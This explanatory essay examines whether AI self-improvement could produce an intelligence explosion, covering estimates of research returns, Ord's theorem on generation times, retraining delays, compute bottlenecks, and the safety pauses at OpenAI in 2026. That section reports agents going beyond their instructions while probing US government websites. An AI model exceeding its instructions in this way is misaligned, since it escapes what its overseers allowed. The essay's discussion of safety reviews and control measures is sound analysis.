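The larger λ is hard to believe if we take it literally. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, with no net loss from duplicated work. This contradicts the findings on other fields that Erdil and colleagues cite. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues averaged to get these exponents, acknowledge that the available data can't determine λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio is more reliable. If it is, we know more about whether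 full automation would accelerate progress than about how fast that acceleration would be.

The equation may also fail at the much faster growth of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

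### How researchers estimate *r*

The simplest method uses a field that has progressed at a steady rate. If the growth rate of *A* is constant, *E*^λ must be rising exactly as fast as *A*^β. It follows that λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of *A*, so

*r* = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *E*

If software efficiency doubles every eight months and research labour doubles every 12, *r* is 1.5.

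Applied to chips, the method gives a surprisingly high *r*, close to 5, because four decades of Moore's law contain about 20 doublings, while an 18-fold rise in researchers is only a little over four. Forethought cites earlier estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though these may be somewhat too high. The figure for labour alone would also be lower, as Chan and colleagues note, because the spending behind Bloom and co-authors' count paid for equipment as well as people. Still, the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find seems to have an *r* far above 1. Moore's law did not become a self-accelerating loop, because faster chips helped engineers but did not replace them, so people still had to supply the extra research labour.

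Erdil and colleagues developed more careful statistical methods and applied them to several kinds of software. For computer vision, they measured output by how little compute it took to train an image-recognition system to a given standard, and input by the number of researchers in the field. The table gives their central estimates, as Forethought reports them, with 90% intervals where available.

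| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the intervals extend well below it. Computer chess, with a central estimate below 1, has unusually good data on progress, because the developers of the chess program Stockfish have updated it frequently since 2013 and its gains are easy to measure. Forethought gives chess less weight than computer vision because chess is further from modern AI. Both points seem fair, but the quality of the data is a reason to give chess more weight.

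Research labour is harder to measure. Erdil and colleagues explain that, for chess, one could count either the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow count often grows much faster in a young field because it starts near zero, and faster growth in labour means a lower *r*. They would like to use the data to choose the best count, but they often found that no measure of labour explained progress significantly better than assuming that labour made no difference.

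The measure of progress matters just as much. Epoch AI, the research group behind many of these estimates, found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. OpenAI had earlier tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months for 2012 to 2019. Using the slower rate in the computer vision estimate, with the same labour data, lowers *r* from 1.4 to about 0.8.

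In 2025, Ho and Whitfill updated the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning for Epoch AI and added one for language models, which matter most for the loop. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1, and only just.

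Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour from the number of papers published in each field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, uses a technique called residual connections that owes much to computer vision research. Paper counts also miss most of the people who train models inside companies. For progress in language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate, so they had to assume it was constant.

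They therefore tried a second approach, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025 as the research input. Their figures give an *r* of about 0.96. This approach has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also builds on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower input growth and raise *r*.

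Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation in September 2026. They took training efficiency to be tripling each year and assumed that research inputs, including staff and compute for experiments, were tripling too. That puts *r* at 1, the threshold. They call the calibration very rough, and it is sensitive to the choice of progress estimate. The table shows what each of the estimates they list implies if research inputs triple every year.

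| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training, average estimate | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All software, lower estimate | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All software, higher estimate | 2.1 |

The estimate of input growth could also be wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If coding agents now make up a large part of the research effort, total inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, and *r* is lower for any given rate of progress.

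### Whether growing compute inflated the estimates

The estimates of *r* for AI come from years when companies were rapidly buying more compute. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimates too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this for language models. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. A modern transformer with all the improvements they tested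 was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before transformers, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains together.

They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 29-fold at a demanding level of performance within their experiments. Extending the trend gave about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when transformers appeared, and about 350-fold at those of 2023. Companies could increase the advantage just by training larger models, without inventing a new design. Yet the usual methods count the increase as software progress, and so attribute it to research labour.

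A change in how companies divide compute between larger models and more training data had a similar but smaller effect. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for to these two changes. For very small models, total progress over the period may have been only about 20-fold.

The rates in the last table suggest that this effect could be large enough to reverse the conclusion. If progress at a fixed scale is closer to 1.5-fold a year than to 2.5-fold, the growth rate of *A* falls by more than half, and *r* falls in the same proportion. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of *r* for language models would drop from 1.9 to about 0.8. This is only an illustration, because the slower rate comes from small models, and a company in an improvement loop would have a very large, if fixed, stock of chips.

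The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), so the 350-fold figure relies on extending a trend far beyond the data. These changes still explained most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key trend by 25% in either direction. However, they did not test better training data, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage.

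Anson Ho and co-authors, who produced the 22,000-fold figure, had looked for the same effect in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found little. They fitted statistical models to the results of many published language models, and some of these statistical models allowed newer algorithms to benefit more from scale. This kind of progress was negligible, and a statistical model that included only this kind predicted results about as poorly as those with no algorithmic progress. Their data cover real language models at many scales, but compute and algorithms improved together over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The experiments could vary one while holding the other fixed, so they are better evidence that the effect exists, though not of its size at the frontier.

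Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect exists but explain it differently. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for them, and might find many that people had overlooked. In that case, the historical record would be weak evidence about *r* at fixed scale, and the true value could be higher than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

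### Gains that the estimates leave out

Most estimates of *r* cover only pre-training, the initial phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Companies also improve models afterwards by training them for particular kinds of work, teaching them to reason at length, or giving them tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual techniques like these often improved performance in a particular area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a increase of about a hundredfold would. A study that counts all of a company's researchers but only some of the gains they produce will underestimate *r*.

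Efficiency may also be a poor measure of what better software contributes to research. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. If so, an AI that has better ideas adds more to the effective workforce than its efficiency suggests. But past progress might have been slower if measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower *r*. Nobody has good data on how a model's intelligence translates into research output.

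To allow for this, Forethought started from the estimates for computer vision and other fields and adjusted them. It judged that techniques applied after pre-training might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might plausibly do the same, which gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. It then reduced the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the stock of chips would stay fixed in a software-only loop. These adjustments are informed guesses, as large as the differences between the original estimates, and the final range extends both above and below 1, so it includes both outcomes. *r* must also fall eventually, since there is a limit to what software can achieve on given hardware.

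### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data, and that experiments would now teach us more. One such experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. In the past, companies changed their data and algorithms together, but an experimenter can vary each separately. If most progress turned out to come from data, Ho and Whitfill would be less confident that software could drive an intelligence explosion, although AI might also learn to produce better data. The existing evidence on how much data matters is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the team behind a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

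Another experiment would randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they found. If researchers with little compute did nearly as well as those with a lot, past progress would have depended more on labour, and the historical estimates of *r* would be more relevant to a loop on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. Such tests are expensive at the scale of the largest models, so only a few companies could run them. They also wouldn't fix the weaknesses of the equation.

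Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both research labour and compute at random, and they propose cheaper versions. Companies could use AI agents as the labour, since it is easier to double the number of agents on a project than the number of people. They could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Companies already know how they divide their research spending, so providing that information would require no experiment. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of this spending pays for running AI systems that do research, which is the input an improvement loop would be expected to increase.

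## How short one round can get

A better training method helps the next round only after a company has used it to train a model, tested that model and put it to work, and the old model does the research until then. The idea production function omits this delay and treats AI progress as smooth. In the equation, every gain in *A*, however small, immediately adds to research labour, and the extra labour immediately starts to raise *A* again.

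Ord compares an AI improvement loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound takes time to travel back to the microphone, so the volume climbs in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. Steps this short are hard to hear, and a smooth equation describes the howl well enough, but an AI company's steps can last for months.

When growth is super-exponential, it matters a great deal whether it happens in steps or continuously. Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and that each three-month round adds *A*² to it. *A* is 2 after one round, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it reaches about 3.3 million after 15 months. If *A* instead grows continuously at a rate of *A*² every three months, it reaches infinity after three months, when the stepped version has only reached 2. The stepped version eventually outgrows every exponential curve, but it is finite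 at every date because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount.

Savings also grow slightly faster if the bank adds interest daily instead of yearly. But Ord points out that with super-exponential growth, how often the gains compound can determine whether there is a singularity.

### Generation time and doubling time

Most discussions of the loop use doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain:

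doubling time = generation time ÷ number of doublings in the round

The number of doublings in the *n*th round is log₂(*A*ₙ ÷ *A*ₙ₋₁), where *A*ₙ is software quality after that round. Doubling times can therefore fall towards zero even if every round takes equally long. Suppose rounds always take six months and multiply *A* by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The doubling time halves with each round, from six months to three, then to about six weeks and about three weeks. After two years *A* has grown 32,768-fold, but the company has completed only four rounds, and *A* never becomes infinite.

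In Solomonoff's model, by contrast, the doubling time halves because the rounds get shorter. The doubling time of each round is not enough to tell these two loops apart.

In the series of nine doublings in 17 months, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. If a round still took three months by then, a company could keep up that pace only by fitting nearly six doublings into each round. Each new system would then have more than 50 times the software quality of the last.

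### Ord's theorem

Ord's main result gives the exact condition for singular growth in a loop that runs in rounds. Write *T*ₙ for the generation time of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ for the amount that this round adds to *A*. Then *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … = ∞

Ord calls the requirement that the generation times add up to a finite number the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the requirement that the gains add up to infinity the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary for *A* to become infinite in a finite time. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make *A* infinite. If the gains add up to a finite number, *A* never passes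 that limit, however many rounds there are. The conditions are also sufficient together, because infinitely many rounds then finish before a fixed date and their gains carry *A* past every finite level.

Suppose the *n*th round takes 1/2ⁿ months. The rounds take half a month, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and all of them fit into one month. Even if each round adds only 1 to *A*, *A* is infinite at the end of the month. Now suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months. These rounds also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite, as in the endless series described earlier. This means that no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity.

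The table applies the theorem to several combinations. The examples with 2^*A* and 1/*n*^1.01 are Ord's.

| Length of the *n*th round, in months | What the round does to *A* | Does *A* reach infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any finite gain | No |
| 1/*n* | Multiplies it by 2^*A* | No |
| 1/2ⁿ | Adds 1 | Yes, after 1 month |
| 1/2ⁿ | Adds 1/2ⁿ | No, the total gain never exceeds 1 |
| 1/*n*^1.01 | Adds 1/*n* | Yes, after about 8.4 years |

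Singular growth can be much slower at first than growth that never becomes singular, as the second and last rows show. If *A* starts at 1 in both, four rounds take a little over two months in both. By then, the loop in the last row, which is on course for a singularity, has raised *A* to about 3, while the loop in the second row, which will never have one, has raised it to a number with 620 digits.

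Ord's earlier example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is super-exponential but not singular, because a growth rate that rises by ten percentage points a month takes infinitely long to become infinite. In a smooth version, the growth rate after *t* months is 0.1*t*. Adding up these rates from the start gives 0.05*t*², so

*A* = *e*^(0.05*t*²)

which is finite for every *t*. This formula gives growth of about 1,300-fold in the first year. If the gains compound only once a month, the figure is about 310-fold. Either would be an extraordinary year for AI, and no round would have to be shorter than a month.

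Both of the theorem's conditions depend on the entire future of the loop, so no measurement over a few rounds can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what comes next. Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence that an explosion is under way. He also recommends looking at how quickly generation times are falling and how far they could fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report these times, especially for pre-training and for later training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

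A company may find it hard to report a generation time. It runs many loops at once, some much faster than others, and its researchers keep improving the software while the next model trains. Ord acknowledges that some loops have no clearly separate generations of AI. A single figure for the whole company would then depend on which improvements the company counted.

### What a fixed delay does

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a smooth equation instead of separate rounds. They start with the fully automated loop from Chan and colleagues' model and add a deployment delay of *D* months. The AI workforce then depends on how good the software was *D* months ago:

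d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*(*t*)^(1 − β) × (*kA*(*t* − *D*))^λ

The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on the current value of *A*, because researchers have already used up the ideas behind the newest software, even if no working system benefits from them yet.

Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay above zero removes the singularity from this model, whatever the value of *r*. If we divide time into stretches of length *D*, the AI workforce throughout the first stretch depends only on software from before it began, so *A* can grow by only a finite amount. The workforce in the second stretch depends on software from the first, which was finite, so growth is again finite, and the same is true of every later stretch.

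Growth in this model can still be extremely fast. If *r* is above 1, the logarithm of *A* eventually grows by a factor of *r* every *D* months. With a delay of three months and an *r* of 1.386, it therefore doubles every

3 × log 2 ÷ log 1.386 ≈ 6.4 months

The logarithm of *A* is proportional to the number of times *A* has doubled since the start. At this pace, a loop that had completed ten doublings would reach 20 after another 6.4 months and 40 after 6.4 more. In just over a year, *A* would grow from a thousand times its starting value to a million times, then to a trillion times.

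That is the long-run pace, and the early rounds are much slower. Suppose software starts out improving at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, and the AI workforce has been constant until then. Solved numerically, the equation gives about 31 months for the first nine doublings, compared with 15.2 months without the delay and 40.5 months at a constant pace. A three-month delay therefore removes more than half of the time that acceleration would have saved over these doublings. After that, each further doubling takes about 1.8 months with the delay and less than two weeks without it. For forecasts of the next few years, the slow start may matter more than the absence of a singularity.

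The proof requires all of the feedback to go through the delay, and Li and colleagues warn that it doesn't cover a loop with an additional, instant channel. No real channel is instant, but some, such as better code for running models, are much faster than three months. If everything worked with a delay of one week, the logarithm of *A* would eventually double about every 15 days, and the absence of a singularity would be little practical comfort. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on which improvements have to wait for a new model, and for how long.

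### Training runs as a limit

The length of a round varies enormously between loops. Ord notes that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips, would take decades, while designing better pre-training takes months. An agent might need only seconds to improve its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work.

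Since the fast loops cover only a small part of AI research, Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find some gains, but the model inside stays the same. In his judgement, continued self-improvement could shorten most loops substantially, but each probably has some minimum duration, which he doesn't estimate for any of them.

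For the largest models, the most obvious obstacle to shortening a round is the training run, which can take three months or more. Forethought considers training time one of the two main obstacles to a software-driven intelligence explosion, along with limited compute for experiments. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, progress could be much slower than the basic model predicts.

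Companies could try to avoid retraining by improving the scaffold or instructions a model receives, briefly training an existing model for a particular purpose, or perhaps modifying parts of it directly. Forethought also raises the possibility that AI researchers would abandon today's methods for an approach that needs little training, but this is hard to assess because nobody knows what that approach would be. The more familiar methods clearly produce gains, but it is uncertain whether they could keep doing so over many rounds. Brief additional training may also get longer. By March 2025, Forethought had observed that the phase after pre-training was becoming longer and more important for what models can do.

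The alternative is to shorten the training run. Its length is partly a choice, since companies weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of compute and the gains from training longer. If models became outdated within weeks, finishing early would be worth much more. In Forethought's example, a company with a two-month training run makes training 30 times more efficient. It could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

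Eth and Davidson argue that if each training run can be somewhat shorter than the last, runs could eventually approach zero duration, so retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But under Ord's theorem, a singularity requires more than each run being somewhat shorter. Runs could keep getting shorter without ever taking less than 30 days, as in the sequence 60, 45, 37.5, 33.75 days and so on. Even if run lengths did approach zero, they would have to do so fast enough to produce a singularity. Eth and Davidson's conclusion about retraining doesn't depend on a singularity, since AI progress could still become very fast with 30-day runs.

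### How much retraining would slow the loop

Davidson estimated how much retraining would delay acceleration in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He first estimated that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its training runs to double the pace of the whole loop. This takes one more doubling of efficiency, which lets the company train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

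Retraining slows acceleration by a larger proportion when acceleration would otherwise be faster. If the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, retraining raises the number to two, so acceleration takes twice as long. With the exponents Chan and colleagues use, the pace would otherwise double after about 2.6 software doublings, so the extra one makes acceleration take about 40% longer.

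This calculation assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as AI took over more of the research. Davidson also built a toy model of a more sudden change, in which training runs still take 100 days (30 in a second version) when AI fully automates research. Software progress starts at about ten times its 2025 pace. The table gives the months until *A* becomes infinite in the model. The cases that accelerate more strongly also start with somewhat shorter doubling times.

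| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In this model, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if training runs last 100 days, and at least twice as long if they last 30 days. Davidson concluded that an explosion would probably take more than ten months unless training runs became shorter before it began, or improvements that don't need retraining turned out to be large. The delay from retraining therefore depends on when companies start shortening their runs, and a company that expects automation has a reason to start early.

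The dates at which *A* becomes infinite also depend on the toy model's convenient assumption that the company retrains its AI continuously. The company uses half of its training compute for this and half for finding better algorithms. Each improvement immediately makes the next day's training more effective, and the training done so far still counts. No complete round has to last a minimum time, so the obstacle in Ord's theorem never arises. If every new model had to be trained from scratch and no training run could be shorter than, say, two weeks, *A* would never become infinite, and the delays would probably be longer.

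Davidson's estimates also assume that a training run needing half the compute takes half the time, which requires many chips to work efficiently in parallel. He warns that if they can't, retraining could slow the loop much more. Training adjusts the model in a long sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so at some point adding chips stops making it faster. Neither of Forethought's reports estimates how short a leading model's training run could become before this happens.

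### Safety reviews and pauses

Before a finished model can start work on its successor, the company has to decide that the model is safe to use. In 2026, these decisions began to affect the length of rounds at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models the company intended to deploy. The company paused to strengthen its security and monitoring after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the two weeks ended. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

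Some of these measures affected the AI workforce. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters for work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, but many Astra workloads were still paused in August, waiting to meet the new standards. In an improvement loop, such a pause interrupts research as well as delaying the next model.

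Another halt followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated computing environments during research, tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after public release.

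Only some delays lengthen a round. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company may still use an unreleased model for its own research, in which case the loop continues. A requirement that applies before or during training is harder to avoid. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

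A review of fixed length takes up a larger share of the round as the other steps get shorter. If training takes 12 weeks and review takes two, review is one seventh of the round. If AI cuts training to one week, review is two thirds of it. Even if training were instant, a company that spent two weeks on review every time could complete at most 26 rounds a year. Monitoring uses compute but doesn't necessarily add time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models being monitored.

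Unlike the physical limits on training, these limits last only as long as people maintain them. Companies may also automate much of the work, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. A pause at one company doesn't bind its competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, and neither company was stopping development altogether. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes accept longer rounds, but they are weak evidence that companies would do so consistently if rounds took days and a two-week pause meant falling several generations behind.

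### The phases of an explosion with a minimum round length

Ord thinks if generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, an explosion might go through four phases. Before AI contributes much, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards the time machines need, and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

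Suppose that every round doubles *A*, that the first takes 4.5 months, and that each later round is 10% shorter until rounds reach a minimum of one month. The shortening lasts for 15 rounds, or almost three years, by which time *A* has grown about 33,000-fold. *A* then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold per year, until it nears its ceiling. If there were no minimum, growth would be the same for the first 15 rounds, but *A* would reach infinity after 45 months. With the one-month minimum, *A* has doubled 24 times by then, which makes it about 17 million times its starting value.

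Growth returns to exponential only if, as Ord assumes, each round multiplies *A* by the same factor. If each round only added a fixed amount, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even though the rounds had stopped getting shorter. This happens in Li and colleagues' model, where a larger AI workforce achieves more within each delay and nothing limits how much research it can do in parallel. Ord considers a constant factor quite plausible, and it seems the safer assumption for later rounds, since some of the experiments in a month of research have to be done one after another, however many researchers there are. But no one has tested either assumption on a loop that AI runs by itself.

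These phases could be dangerous without being singular. Even the tenfold speed-up Ord describes could leave too little time for safety research and for society to respond. If a round still took three months at that pace, each new system would have about 100 times the software quality of the last. Ord warns that with jumps this large, society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

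## Limits from computing power, data and tasks AI cannot do

A round also needs inputs that do not grow when AI improves, such as human work on tasks that AI can't do, chips for experiments, and training data. By Amdahl's law, any one of them can end up setting the length of the round.

Suppose a round used to take people 100 days. AI now does 95% of the work 20 times as fast, and the other 5% takes as long as before. AI's part takes 4.75 days and the rest takes five, so the round takes 9.75 days and is about ten times as fast. If AI became a million times as fast at its part, the round would still take slightly over five days. However fast AI does its 95%, the round cannot become more than 20 times as fast as before.

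That limit is 1 divided by the share of the work that stays slow, so it rises as AI takes on more tasks. It doubles to 40 when the slow share falls to 2.5%, and doubles again to 80 at 1.25%. The table shows the length in days of four successive rounds if AI's speed doubles each round, if the slow share halves each round, or both.

| Round | AI gets faster, slow share stays at 5% | Slow share halves, AI stays 20 times as fast | Both |
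|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

Rounds keep halving only if AI both gets faster and takes over more of the work. If it only gets faster, rounds never fall below five days, because the human work alone takes that long. If it only takes over more of the work, the limit is also five days, because an AI that is 20 times as fast as people needs that long to do everything.

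### How fast the human share has to shrink

*What if we could automate invention?* explains a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which growth accelerates rapidly only if invention is fully automated. If people still have to do some of the work, and that work is important enough, growth stays steady.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same kind of model to AI research but lets the share of work done by humans shrink as AI improves. Although that share never reaches zero, progress can keep accelerating if AI takes over new tasks fast enough and also gets more research out of the same chips fast enough on the tasks it already does. Neither can make up for the other, because if AI improves only at its existing tasks, the remaining human work holds research back, and if it only takes on new tasks, an AI workforce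 of fixed size has to cover more of them.

The limit of 20 in the example assumes that every round needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's model, a company can partly make up for a scarce kind of work by doing more of the others, which raises the limit. With the paper's main setting, a human share of 5% would cap research output at about 2,200 times what the human staff could produce alone. Settings used in other models of AI-driven growth would put this cap anywhere from 400 to more than 8,000. That range is too wide to predict from it when human work would become the main constraint.

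How fast the cap rises is somewhat easier to estimate. Nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Based on how long skilled people take to do METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon moves about 60% of the remaining human work to AI. The horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute.

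On these figures, the human share is shrinking about 3.5 times as fast as it must for progress to keep accelerating (95% interval 0.6 to 8.2). Even with no substitution between tasks, the same inputs would give a ratio of about 1.4. The efficiency condition is much closer to failing. It is essentially the test of whether *r* is above 1, applied to the compute needed to run AI, and Tadepalli estimates *r* at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52).

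Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges that published evidence supports, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of choice. A more reliable result is that the efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. This suggests that tasks AI can't do are a smaller obstacle than the growing difficulty of making AI more efficient.

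Task length is only a crude guide to what AI can do. People may still have to do some short tasks because they need unusual judgement, or because a law or company rule requires a person to do them. If the share of such tasks stopped shrinking at even 1% of the work, rounds would eventually stop getting shorter, whatever the earlier trend in time horizons.

### Substitution between researchers and compute

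Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute they need to test their ideas. If two million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people and shared the same chips for experiments, each would have a thousandth as much compute. Whether that stops the acceleration depends on how well extra thought can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use about σ% more compute per researcher. Suppose wages double and the price of compute stays the same. If companies then use four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2. If they use twice as much, σ is 1, and if they can't change the mix, σ is 0.

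The usual equation for research effort *F*, with compute *C* and labour *L* given equal weight, is

*F* = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to *F* = 2 ÷ (1/*C* + 1/*L*). If *C* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, 1/*L* falls toward zero and *F* can't exceed 2. The table shows what happens at other values when compute stays fixed and research effort starts at 1.

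| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Ideas keep getting harder to find while effort levels off, so progress must eventually slow. But the ceiling can be very high. If σ is 0.9, a loop could speed up research considerably before the shortage of compute stopped it.

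Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a software loop accelerates without limit. If σ is above 1, this happens when *r* is above 1, as in the simpler models. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to be higher, because only part of research effort grows with the AI workforce. It must exceed 2 if compute and the AI workforce have equal weights, and with Chan and colleagues' *r* of 1.39, compute could have a weight of at most 28%. If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, because a human team of constant size could then have set off an explosion by itself.

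### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. On this estimate, labour can readily replace compute.

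However, the companies were also training much larger models. If an idea has to work at nearly the scale of the largest model, the limit is the number of experiments of that size a company can afford. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model comes to need 100 times as much. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much as before.

Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data support an intelligence explosion on fixed chips if small experiments are good enough, but rule one out if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

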